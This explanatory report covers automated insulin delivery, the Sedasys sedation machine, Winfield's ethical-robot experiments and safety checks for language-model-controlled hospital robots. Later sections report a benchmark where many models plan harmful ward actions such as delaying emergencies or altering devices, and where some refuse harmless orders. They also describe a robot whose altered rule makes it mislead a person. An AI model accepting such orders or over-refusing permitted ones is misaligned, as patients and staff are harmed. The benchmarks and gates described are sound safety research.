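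Automating insulin delivery is harder in some ways on a hospital ward, because illness, steroids and irregular meals all change how much insulin a patient needs. Researchers in Bern and Cambridge tested a fully automated system on general wards between 2016 and 2017. They randomly assigned 136 adults with type 2 diabetes to this system or to ordinary insulin treatment for up to 15 days. Nobody entered meals into the controller or requested a bolus.

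Patients on the automated system spent 65.8 percent of the time with glucose between 100 and 180 mg/dL, compared with 41.5 percent for the others. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with low glucose, and neither had a severe episode. Staff also recorded 18 readings above 360 mg/dL in the automated group, compared with 41 in the other group.

Some of this benefit may have come from the sensor, because the automated system received continuous readings while staff treating the control group relied on occasional finger-prick tests and could not see the sensor data. The trial also excluded people with type 1 diabetes and did not cover intensive care. It still showed that a machine can dose ward patients for days without staff approving each dose, while nurses continue their routine blood tests as an independent check.

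Later results for Control-IQ are consistent with the first trial. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found that time in range improved by 11.75 percentage points, but it did not find a clear reduction in low glucose during the day. In everyday use, *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) found that 9,451 users kept the automation on for a median of 94.2 percent of the time. The study included only people who had used the system for at least a year and uploaded their data, so it left out those who gave up early.

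*Real‐World Experience With Control‐IQ Technology in Saudi Children With Insulin‐Dependent Diabetes* reports a larger change at one clinic, where time in range rose from 45.6 to 68.8 percent. These children had previously injected insulin several times a day, and the study had no control group. The new pumps, the sensors and close follow-up by the clinic could have contributed, so the 23-point rise can't be attributed to the dosing software alone.

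### Failures in use

In March 2019, partway through the main Control-IQ trial, investigators found a software error that could wrongly stop insulin for up to several hours or deliver an unwanted bolus when insulin restarted. Control-IQ had a dedicated module to prevent low glucose, but the error still affected delivery. The investigators turned off automatic dosing for 33 patients for up to four weeks, until they could install a corrected version at home. Nobody suffered serious harm. The patients could run their pumps by hand, which they already knew how to do.

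Hardware failures caused most of the other problems in that trial. The Control-IQ group reported 17 adverse events and the control group two, though the Control-IQ group was twice as large. Most were episodes of high glucose after an infusion set failed, and one patient developed ketoacidosis. Brown and colleagues suspected that stricter reporting for an experimental pump partly explained the gap, because days with raised ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis, were no more common in the Control-IQ group. The failures still expose a weakness, because the controller can detect rising glucose but may have no direct way to detect whether the insulin reached the body.

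Similar problems occurred outside that trial. Three of the Saudi children developed mild to moderate ketoacidosis linked to technical faults. In a 13-week trial of 102 children aged two to six, two children on Control-IQ and one in the control group had severe hypoglycaemia, according to *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation*. The rates were the same because the Control-IQ group was twice as large, but there were too few cases to determine whether automation changes this risk.

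A phone app for monitoring an insulin pump can also interfere with the pump. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that could crash and restart repeatedly. Reconnecting to the pump each time drained its battery, which could make the pump shut down and stop delivering insulin.

### What made approval possible

Automated insulin delivery aims to control glucose, which a cheap sensor can measure continuously. The controller uses the glucose readings to set each dose, and researchers use the same readings to judge whether the treatment worked, so a six-month trial of 168 people was enough for a clear result. Researchers also have good estimates of how quickly insulin acts and how much a unit lowers glucose. They can use these to set limits on a controller and test it on simulated patients before anyone wears it.

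On 13 December 2019, the FDA created a category for "interoperable automated glycemic controllers", programs that calculate insulin doses from glucose readings and command a connected pump to deliver them. It put them in class II, its middle tier of risk, and attached special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of device. MobiHealthNews reported that these cover clinical evidence, cybersecurity and reliable connections between devices. The FDA acknowledged that a controller could still miscalculate a dose or lose contact with the pump. Later products can use the same category without each company negotiating new rules. Medtronic's low-glucose software did so in 2026.

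The FDA later published broader, non-binding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It came too late to explain Control-IQ's authorisation. It matters because it extends the same approach to other machines that measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically, such as ventilators and anaesthesia pumps.

The guidance recommends limits on the dose, its rate of change and the total delivered, including any drug "the body has not yet responded to". It also recommends a log of mode changes and human interventions. If a fallback requires a person to act, the manufacturer should account for the person's response time and test whether they can do the task. Before automation resumes, the device should prompt the person to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. This would let an insulin pump account for insulin injected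 with a pen.

The FDA warns that a closed loop can hide a patient's decline by compensating for it. Suppose a ward patient develops an infection that raises their need for insulin. With ordinary treatment, their glucose would rise and a nurse might investigate. An automated pump could deliver more insulin and keep glucose normal, so the only visible sign would be the growing dose. The FDA therefore recommends that devices show current and past doses, with alarms where necessary.

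The guidance is less helpful for learned controllers. It calls for manufacturers to describe the model, its training and the patients whose data they used, but it makes no specific recommendations for machine learning and directs them to discuss their plans with the agency.

### Sedasys, a machine that left the market

Sedasys delivered propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during examinations of the bowel and the upper digestive tract. It monitored oxygen, heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and whether the patient responded to prompts. Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company, designed it for doctors and nurses without anaesthesia training to operate.

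An FDA advisory panel backed Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys sedation system in May 2009, provided that a three-person team was present, according to The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*. But the FDA refused approval in 2010, and the company appealed, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reported. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the refusal. Its objections included a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*.

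The FDA approved Sedasys in 2013 for minimal to moderate sedation of healthy patients, on the condition that an anaesthesia provider be on call for emergencies (Johnson & Johnson, *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System*, 2013). A former president of the anaesthesiologists' society, quoted in a magazine for surgical centres, found this condition unclear (Gapinski, 2016). "On call" could mean in the room, a few minutes away or somewhere in the building, and the difference matters greatly if a patient stops breathing.

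Ethicon stopped selling Sedasys in March 2016. It said that it wanted to invest in faster-growing products and denied that safety played any part. The device had a class 1 recall, the most serious kind, in 2015, but ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* attributes this to unapproved disinfecting methods that damaged the control unit's plastic, not to a dosing fault. A head of gastroenterology in Seattle, whose hospital had used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures, told Gapinski that the company had described the decision as purely economic.

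Sedasys, an automated sedation system, was financially unattractive to clinics. It cost $150 to $200 per case, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia provider. But the provider billed separately, while the clinic had to pay for Sedasys out of its fixed fee for the procedure. Sedasys therefore reduced the total cost of treatment but increased the clinic's own costs. The machine itself could cost the clinic up to $200,000. Its approval excluded many of the clinics' patients, and some managers feared lawsuits. Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* adds that anaesthesiologists strongly opposed the machine and that its maker was restructuring its device business.

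So the withdrawal of Sedasys is not evidence that automated sedation was unsafe, but it helps explain why insulin was an easier place to start. An insulin pump takes over a tiring job that patients mostly do themselves, and in many failures the wearer has time to eat sugar or inject insulin. Sedasys took over a paid professional's job but still needed that professional nearby, because sedated patients can't rescue themselves.

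## A robot that simulates and scores its actions before it moves

The monitors in aircraft and insulin pumps guard against harm that the machine or its user is about to cause, and each has a prepared response. In a hospital, a person can also be in danger from something unrelated to the machine. Suppose a patient with poor eyesight is walking towards an open stairwell as a delivery robot passes. A collision monitor would approve the robot's path because the robot isn't going to hit anyone. A porter passing by would stop the patient. For a robot to do this, its software has to predict what will happen to the patient under each action the robot could take, including carrying on.

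Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, and his colleagues built small robots that predict the outcomes of their possible actions, using a component they called a consequence engine. Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst later developed the idea into an ethical layer, a module that predicts these outcomes and scores them against set rules before the robot acts. The layer can block an action or substitute a different one. The work is still experimental. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), Winfield wrote that there were no ethical robots in real-world use and that he did not expect any for some years.

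### The loop

The consequence engine starts from the current positions of the robot and the people near it. It lists the robot's possible next actions and runs each one in an onboard simulator, which contains models of the surroundings, the robot and other moving agents, and an exact copy of the robot's controller. It then scores each predicted outcome. In the simplest version, the engine only blocks unsafe actions, and the ordinary controller chooses among the rest, as Robohub's *Ethical robots* explains. The loop then repeats. Winfield's robots typically evaluate 30 possible actions every half second.

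*Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) illustrates the scoring with a robot and a person both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot can detect the hole, but the person hasn't seen it. A score of 0 means completely safe and 10 means very dangerous.

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into hole |
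| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into hole |

If the human has the same danger score for every action, the engine allows the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it selects the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here the human scores 4 if the robot turns right and 10 under the other three actions, so the robot turns right and bumps into them. An ordinary collision monitor would have blocked this action and allowed the robot to stand still while the person fell.

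### Rescuing one person, then two

Winfield's group tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots used in teaching and research. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) explains that the hole was only a marked square on a robot-football pitch, and that the researchers told the ethical robot where the square was. The human was played by another e-puck, which could not detect the square and drove straight towards it.

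The ethical robot saved the "human", which was another robot, in every run. It left its own route and moved into the other robot's path, triggering that robot's collision avoidance and turning it away from the hole. Winfield has since explained that the score of 4 for a collision stood for this avoidance manoeuvre, so the robots did not collide.

The robots' software was also more complicated than the table suggests. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports that the software scored each action with a weighted sum of factors. These included how close the action took the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot or a human, and how close it brought the robot to the humans. The robot then took the action with the highest score.

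The group then added a second endangered "human". They deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. In 33 runs, the robot rescued both humans 3 times, one of them 16 times and neither 14 times, saving 22 of 66 humans in total. In the runs where it saved neither, it clearly had time to save one.

The videos showed why. The robot would start towards one human, switch to the other almost immediately, and lose so much time that it reached neither. Winfield calls this dithering. The engine chose again every half second and kept no record of its previous choice, so small changes in position could reverse the decision.

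Winfield and colleagues considered having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, but they called this just as bad. That seems too harsh for these trials, where sticking with either human would probably have saved somebody in most of the 14 failed runs. Their criticism makes more sense when the scene is changing, because the human the robot chose first might stop safely without help. A compromise is to let the robot switch only when the new option is clearly better.

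### The ethical layer on humanoid robots

In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) turned the engine into a separate ethical layer that engineers could add to many kinds of robot. Most robot controllers work at three levels. They set a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221, break it into tasks, such as opening a door, and turn the tasks into movements. The ethical layer can check proposed goals, tasks or movements. Because the layer is separate, engineers can examine it without examining the whole controller, and it can record the reasons for its choices.

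Vanderelst and Winfield needed rules to test, so they used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from science fiction. The laws say that a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm through inaction, must obey orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. The researchers did not expect these laws to suit many practical uses, if any.

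The researchers tested the layer on NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One NAO, the ethical robot, had the layer, and another played the human. The destinations were two small tables, A and B, and the researchers could designate either as dangerous. About once a second, the layer inferred the human's destination from where it was looking and predicted that it would walk there in a straight line. The layer then simulated up to five options for the ethical robot: going to either table or to one of three points on the human's predicted path.

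The layer scored the safety of each robot by its predicted final distance *d*, in metres, from the dangerous table:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The score is 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres from it and 0.92 at half a metre. The layer treated the human as safe if the human's score was above 0.75, or more than about 36 centimetres from the table. In the 2016 version, if the human was safe and had given no order, an option's total was the human's score plus the robot's. Otherwise, only the human's score counted.

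Suppose the human is walking to the dangerous table. If the robot doesn't intervene, the human will reach the table and the total will be 0.08, however safe the robot is. If the robot can stand half a metre from the table and stop the human 1 metre from it, the total is 1.00 + 0.92 = 1.92. The layer therefore sends the robot to intercept the human, although this brings it closer to danger.

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) reports four experiments. The researchers used the same code in all four and changed only the destinations, the orders and which table was dangerous.

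| Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own destination is dangerous and the human stands still | Went to the safe table |
| The human orders it to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| The human walks towards the dangerous table | Intercepted the human, then went to its own destination |
| The same, after the human has ordered it to the other table | Intercepted the human, then obeyed |

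These results show that the loop can run on a physical robot and apply an order of priorities, but they provide little evidence about its reliability. The researchers plotted five trials of the first experiment, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45 percent. The task was also easier than work on a ward would be. Overhead cameras tracked both robots 30 times a second, the dangerous place was known in advance, and the ethical robot could walk at 8 centimetres per second, while the robot playing the human could walk at only 3.

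When Vanderelst and Winfield sent two humans towards two dangerous tables, the robot went to the slower one, who was in less immediate danger. Stopping the faster human first and then trying to reach the slower one would have made more sense. But the layer added the two humans' safety scores and looked for the best single action, so it could not plan one rescue after another. The researchers had not foreseen this behaviour and took it as a reason to verify such software formally, which means proving mathematically that it has a stated property.

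### What the proofs cover

Dennis and colleagues had already tried this on the consequence engine using model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of another program and tests whether a stated property always holds. This method needs a limited number of states, so they rewrote the engine and replaced the football pitch with a grid of 25 squares that had the hole in its centre. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

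They proved that the robot always reached its own destination. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. They could prove only that the robot prevented a fall when it registered a human in danger and had a safe path to them. On the grid, one human never fell and the other fell about 72 percent of the time. This difference was mainly due to the grid, because the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner. The e-pucks had behaved very differently, so the grid was a poor predictor of how real robots would behave.

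Dennis and colleagues then checked the engine's choices without any simulated surroundings. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 possible sets of predictions. The outcomes were the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. They proved that the engine would choose an action that put the human in the hole only if every other action did too.

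This result is stronger for the part it covers because it does not depend on the layout of a grid. But it assumes that the simulator's predictions are correct, and they may not be. Dennis and colleagues also note that the engine looks only one action ahead, so it could choose a harmless action that leaves only harmful ones.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues redesigned the layer to make it easier to verify. The controller no longer has to list every possible action. If all its proposals would leave the human too close to danger, a planner in the layer proposes three points where the robot could intercept the human. An "ethical black box" records the layer's predictions and the reasons for its choice of action.

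The redesigned layer first compares two options by how far each leaves the human from danger. If both are good enough, it compares how well they carry out the human's order, and then how safe they are for the robot. Because the layer doesn't add the scores together, a large benefit to the robot can't outweigh a danger to the human, and a person reading the log can see which comparison decided the choice.

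The new layer passed the same four tests on NAO robots, although the paper presents only one representative trial of each. In the rescue trials, the simulator predicted walking times inaccurately, and the robot reached the human from the side rather than head-on. The rescue still worked because the layer made a new plan about once a second. In a fifth trial, an extra rule favoured interception points where the robot would have longer to wait. The robot then got directly into the human's path, but it stopped the human much closer to the danger.

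Bremner and colleagues proved that the layer's choices follow Asimov's laws whatever information it receives, but only for small numbers of options. With two options, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three, they gave up after a week. They then assumed that if option A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. With that assumption, each proof took between 64 and 76 hours and covered about 1.7 million states. They considered three options sufficient because the planner adds three at a time, though in the rescue trials the robot compared five. The delay is tolerable because the proofs only have to run once, before the robot goes into use. However, a hospital robot with dozens of options would need a different method.

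### Care robots

Two projects applied similar ideas to care. In one, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked on a problem caused by Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen a patient's face so that it no longer shows emotion. Carers may misread this as coldness or lack of interest. The researchers designed a robot that sits in on conversations between patients and carers and steps in when one of them threatens the other's dignity. Shim and Arkin call the robot's rule-based module an intervening ethical governor in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*. The module uses signs such as voice volume and facial movements to determine when and how the robot should intervene, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots could act as ethical mediators between patients and caregivers*. Ronald Arkin explains in *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver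 Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators* that the project reuses an ethical architecture he first developed for the military.

This governor judges people's behaviour, which is harder than measuring the distance to a hole. A carer may raise their voice because they are angry or because the patient is hard of hearing, and a robot that rebukes the carer in the second case could harm their relationship with the patient. The evidence so far doesn't show how often this would happen. Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* reports that the researchers ran the governor on a humanoid in simulated situations, then showed videos to people aged 60 or older and asked whether the robot had responded appropriately. Such interviews can improve the rules but can't show that the robot protects anyone's dignity in a real conversation. A later model by Pettinati and Arkin identifies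 several kinds of problem in the relationship and chooses an intervention for the most urgent one.

Michael and Susan Anderson, who study machine ethics, programmed a robot to remind a patient to take medicine. As Vanderelst and Winfield describe the rule, the robot should accept a patient's refusal if the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are both below set thresholds. Otherwise, it should keep reminding the patient. The robot might accept a refusal to take a vitamin tablet, but it would keep reminding a patient who refused epilepsy medicine. A health worker or a database can supply the expected benefit and harm, so the robot does not have to simulate the patient's body.

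Bremner and colleagues explain that the Andersons' system, GenEth, learns its principle from the judgements of ethicists by inductive logic programming, a method that finds a general rule to fit a set of examples. Unlike most learned systems, it produces a rule that people can read, so a nurse could in principle find out why the robot kept reminding a patient. But patients may not share the ethicists' judgements, and two patients facing the same risk may reasonably disagree about whether a robot should keep reminding them.

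### Errors and delays in the simulation

A robot that evaluates its own actions needs a good model of people, but the models in these experiments were very simple. The simulated human walks in a straight line, stops when a robot comes within half a metre and does not know which places are dangerous. On a ward, a confused patient might walk into the robot instead of stopping. A robot that assumed people were unaware of stairs would try to block every nurse who wanted to use them. Such false alarms would be far more common than real rescues, because nearly everyone who walks towards a staircase intends to use it. The score for a collision would also have to change, because a bump that only diverts an e-puck could break a frail patient's hip.

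Time is another constraint. With one evaluation a second, a NAO moves at most 8 centimetres between evaluations, but a person walking at normal speed covers more than a metre. A more detailed simulation would predict people's movements better but take longer to run, so the robot could test fewer options.

Vanderelst and Winfield reply that simulation can handle situations programmers didn't anticipate, because the robot works out the hazards of the current arrangement of people and obstacles as it goes. Frequent replanning can also correct small errors, as it did in Bremner and colleagues' trials. Replanning is a convincing remedy for timing errors, because each new prediction starts from fresh measurements. It helps much less when the model is wrong about how people behave, since every prediction then repeats the mistake.

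A learned world model, a network trained to predict what follows an action, could replace the simulator. Vanderelst and Winfield cite a 2005 experiment in which a neural network predicted how a robot's sensor readings would change after an action. They expect learned predictions to need less computation than a simulation but point out that a simulation can be right about situations the robot has never met. A learned model would also be hard to inspect. Even if a proof showed that the layer always chose the option with the best predicted outcome, engineers would need separate evidence that the predictions were accurate.

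### Who chooses the scores

The numbers in a scoring table reflect decisions about whose interests count and by how much, even though they look like measurements. In Winfield's example, the low-speed collision also has the lowest combined score, 4 + 4 = 8, so the robot would choose it whether it considered the human alone or added the two scores. If the collision damaged the robot more seriously and scored 7 for it, the total would be 11, compared with 10 for standing still. A robot that added the scores would then let the person fall, while one following the original rule would still save them.

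Vanderelst and Winfield chose the shape of their safety curve arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results. That is reassuring for a test arena, but on a ward the equivalent numbers would determine how much risk a robot could expose a patient to. Bremner and colleagues make these choices easier to see by keeping the measures separate and naming each threshold, but somebody still has to set the thresholds. A strict order of priorities can also give poor results, because even a minor inconvenience to a person may outweigh the destruction of the robot.

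A deeper objection is that the robot considers only consequences. Many people think that a patient's right to refuse treatment matters even when refusal leads to a worse outcome. Winfield asked the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper about this and quotes her answer in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). She thought the robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, but that this fell short of choosing the right action all things considered. The Andersons' rule partly addresses the objection by letting a patient's refusal stand when little is at risk, though the robot, not the patient, applies the risk threshold.

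### The same layer with a different rule

A robot that can predict which actions will help a person can also predict which will harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with a NAO robot that helped a stand-in human win a simple game. After they slightly changed the robot's rule for valuing outcomes, it competed with the stand-in or misled it instead.

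The researchers worried about dishonest manufacturers, users who choose bad settings and hackers who alter the rules of a whole fleet. Their 2016 paper had listed easily changed ethical settings as an advantage, but in 2018 they recommended fixing the rules so that neither users nor support engineers could alter them. They also considered encrypting the rules, or having the robot check them with a secure server and switch off its ethical behaviour if the check failed. But they doubted that these measures would stop a determined attacker, and concluded that the risks cast serious doubt on building ethical decisions into safety-critical robots at all. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield acknowledges that he had previously thought the benefits outweighed the risks. He argues that people must always be responsible for a robot's behaviour, whether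 or not it has an ethical layer.

Attackers can also misuse robots and pumps that have no ethical layer, so the extra risk from adding one depends on what it is allowed to do. If the layer can only block actions, an attacker who controls it can stop the robot or remove a protection, which is serious if the robot is carrying urgent medicine. If the layer can also start actions, as the rescues required, the attacker can direct the robot towards people. This is a good reason for a hospital to limit the layer to a short list of interventions, such as stopping, sounding a warning or calling a nurse.

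### Evaluation inside or outside the robot

An ethical layer is separate from the controller, but the two may share sensors, a computer and a map. Winfield's engine contains a copy of the controller to predict what the controller will do. If the robot's position estimate is wrong by a metre and the controller plans a path into an obstacle as a result, the layer will approve the path. An outside monitor with its own laser scanner would still detect the obstacle.

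The argument for evaluating actions inside the robot is that an outside monitor usually has too little information to compare them. A scanner can stop a robot that is about to hit a patient, but it has no data on where the patient is going or what else the robot could do. Engineers can combine the two by letting the ethical layer choose among actions while a simpler outside monitor can still stop the robot.

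If the outside monitor forbids the robot from coming within half a metre of a person, it will also block the manoeuvre that saved the e-puck from the hole. Engineers could let the ethical layer override the monitor in emergencies, but then the robot could hit a patient after one wrong prediction. On a ward with staff nearby, it seems safer to keep the monitor's limit and have the robot call out a warning.

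## Checks on hospital robots that take orders in plain language

Hospital delivery robots do a narrow set of tasks today. Moxi, made by the Texas company Diligent Robotics, collects lab samples and carries linens, medication and patients' belongings. The company says 25 US hospitals use it, according to CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*. Engineers can list most of what such a robot will do and check each task in advance, but they can't do this if nurses, patients and visitors give it orders in their own words.

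Researchers are building these robots around large language models. The model receives the order, a description of the room and a list of the robot's skills, such as driving to a place or picking up an object. It plans a sequence of these skills, which ordinary robot software carries out. A collision monitor would keep the robot from hitting a bed, but not from taking one patient's medicine to another patient.

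### How often language models accept harmful orders

The simplest safeguard would be for the language model itself to refuse harmful orders. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested how reliably 72 models do this. They assembled 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories: delaying an emergency response, discriminating between patients, committing physical abuse, giving wrong treatment, breaching privacy, damaging the hospital, obstructing staff, stealing supplies and changing medical devices without authorization.

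The simulated patient room contained three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical devices, and the robot had 11 skills. Each model received one instruction at a time and could either refuse or reply with a plan. A simple program acknowledged each action as if the robot had carried it out. GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, then judged whether the response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the share of responses judged to have broken at least one principle.

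The mean violation rate was 54.4 percent. Individual models ranged from 6.3 percent, or about 17 of the 270 instructions, to 98.1 percent. The median was 23.7 percent for proprietary models, which companies offer as an online service, and 72.8 percent for open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. Privacy rules may prevent hospitals from sending patient data to an outside company, which would make open-weight models easier for them to use, even though these models were generally more likely to accept a harmful order.

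Newer and larger models were generally safer. Extra medical training did not reliably make models safer. Of 14 medical models, only 7 had a lower violation rate than the general model they were based on.

Most model families did worse on emergency delays and device changes than on theft and destruction. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the wording of a destructive order makes its purpose obvious. But a request to change a ventilator's settings may be routine from a doctor and dangerous from a visitor, and the words alone may not show which it is. To judge such an order, the robot needs to know who is speaking and what that person is allowed to do, which better training of the language model can't supply.

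The researchers also tried a safety prompt, a reminder to act responsibly that they placed before and after each instruction. They gave it to the 17 models with violation rates above 80 percent, and the mean rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 percent. With the prompt, one small medical model also refused 96.3 percent of harmless instructions, up from 7.0 percent.

Models can also refuse harmless orders by mistake. To measure how often this happens, the researchers rewrote all 270 instructions as harmless ones. Without the safety prompt, the models refused an average of 11.9 percent of them. Across all the models, those with fewer violations did not refuse more harmless orders, but within the Claude and Gemini families they did.

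Rates on a real ward could differ, because the test covered only action plans, with no physical robot and no separate monitor to block a bad plan. Models from OpenAI's GPT family both wrote the instructions and judged the responses, so they may share blind spots. The researchers checked only 45 responses by hand, and they switched off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, for every model that allowed it. The newest models dated from April 2026, and later ones may do better if the trend has continued. Even so, the results are good evidence that a hospital should not rely on the language model's refusals as its only check.

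### A gate between the order and the robot

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) put a separate check, SafeGate, in front of the planner. SafeGate uses a language model to look for hazards and applies fixed rules to decide what to do about them. It checks an order before the robot plans, checks the plan before the robot moves, and monitors the robot as it works.

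The language model receives the order, a description of the scene, a profile of the person the robot will serve and a statement of what the robot can do. It looks for four types of hazard, which Obi and colleagues adapted from international safety standards for machinery and personal care robots. Physical hazards can injure people or damage objects. Psychological hazards include fear and loss of privacy. Operational hazards arise when a task exceeds the robot's abilities, and consequential hazards arise when an action succeeds but its result is dangerous.

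The model looks for each type at three levels: the task alone, the task in its surroundings, and the task for this particular person. This makes 12 cells. One of the example orders in the paper is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". If a parent gave this order on a hospital ward, the model might fill in the cells like this:

| | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
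| Task alone | Coffee can scald | None | Gripper may tip the cup | Hot cup left unattended |
| With surroundings | Robot may hit a drip stand and spill | Robot may disturb other patients | Doorway may be too narrow | Spill makes the floor slippery |
| With this person | A child burns more easily | Robot may frighten a child | Robot may not recognise the daughter | Child may pull the cup over later |

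For each hazard, the model records how severe it is, whether the robot can prevent it and how certain the model is. It also lists missing facts and marks those critical to the decision. It is instructed to flag anything unknown about the person rather than assume it is safe.

SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template from a human-written library. A template for hot liquids, for example, would contain conditions for carrying them safely, with blanks for the object and the person. SafeGate would fill the blanks with "coffee" and "daughter". If no template fits, it marks the hazard as unmatched.

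The gate itself contains no language model. It goes through these rules in order and stops at the first one that applies:

| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot can't prevent a severe hazard | Reject |
| 2 | It is unclear whether the robot can prevent a severe hazard | Defer and ask a question |
| 3 | A hazard has no template | Defer until somebody adds one |
| 4 | A critical fact is missing | Defer and ask a question |
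| 5 | The model is unsure about a critical hazard | Defer and ask a question |
| 6 | None of these | Authorise |

"Severe" here means a rating of high or critical. The same list of hazards and missing facts always produces the same decision, and SafeGate records the rule it applied. An engineer can therefore trace a bad decision to a rule or to the information SafeGate received.

If the gate authorises the order, SafeGate combines the matching templates into a contract with three kinds of condition. Invariants must be true throughout the task, guards must be true before a particular action, and abort conditions must never become true. The planner receives the contract in ordinary language and proposes a sequence of actions.

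Planners make mistakes, so SafeGate also checks the proposed plan. It predicts the state after each action, including what the robot is holding, where people are, which doors are open and whether an object is hot or sealed. It then uses Z3, a program that tests logical conditions, to check the plan against the contract. The plan passes only if every invariant is true in every state, every guard is true just before its action, and no abort condition is true in any state. If the plan fails, the planner can try again a limited number of times before SafeGate rejects the order.

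The run-time monitor then checks the same contract against the real scene, testing guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. If any check fails, the monitor halts the robot and rejects every later action, so the planner can't override the stop by proposing a different plan.

### The coffee order, step by step

Obi and colleagues do not trace the coffee order through the system, so the details here are hypothetical. The parent has not given the daughter's age, which the model marks as a critical missing fact. Suppose the library has templates for all the hazards and a lid would prevent scalding. The first three rules then don't apply, but the fourth does, so SafeGate asks how old the daughter is.

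If she is four, the model runs its analysis again and may conclude that nothing the robot can do would make the delivery safe. The gate would then reject the order. If she is thirty, the gate might authorise it with this contract:

- Invariant: the cup has a lid on whenever the robot is holding it.
- Guard: before the robot hands over the cup, the daughter is within reach.
- Abort condition: somebody else is within 30 centimetres of the cup.

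The planner first proposes to pick up the coffee, drive to the daughter's bed and hand it over. This plan fails the check because the cup has no lid after the robot picks it up. A second plan, which starts by putting on the lid, passes. If the monitor detects after the drive that the lid has come off, it stops the robot.

This example also shows a gap in the monitoring. If the whole drive is a single action that takes 40 seconds and the lid comes off after 5, the monitor won't detect this for another 35 seconds. Engineers could divide the drive into shorter actions, or have the monitor check the lid and the people nearby continuously.

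Halting may not be a good fallback either. A robot that stops while carrying urgent medicine needs a way to call someone, because the monitor will block it from finishing the delivery.

### What the SafeGate tests showed

Obi and colleagues first tested the hazard analysis, matching and gate on 230 written commands. They compared SafeGate with two language models that judged the commands directly, and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check robot plans against safety constraints.

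| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands, though its true error rate on such commands could be as high as about 3 percent. The two language models didn't authorise any either, but SafeGate raised far fewer false alarms than they did. It blocked 6 of the 83 safe commands, while GPT-4o, the model SafeGate itself used, blocked 40 when it judged them alone. Staff on a ward would soon stop using a robot that questioned half of their ordinary requests.

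SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands. The benchmark labelled 46 commands as ones where the system should ask for more information, but SafeGate asked in only about 13 of those cases. Obi and colleagues say that it could resolve others through structured reasoning and authorised them, but by the benchmark's labels these were mistakes. This is probably the most important weakness in the results, because orders on a ward often leave something out, such as which patient or which bottle.

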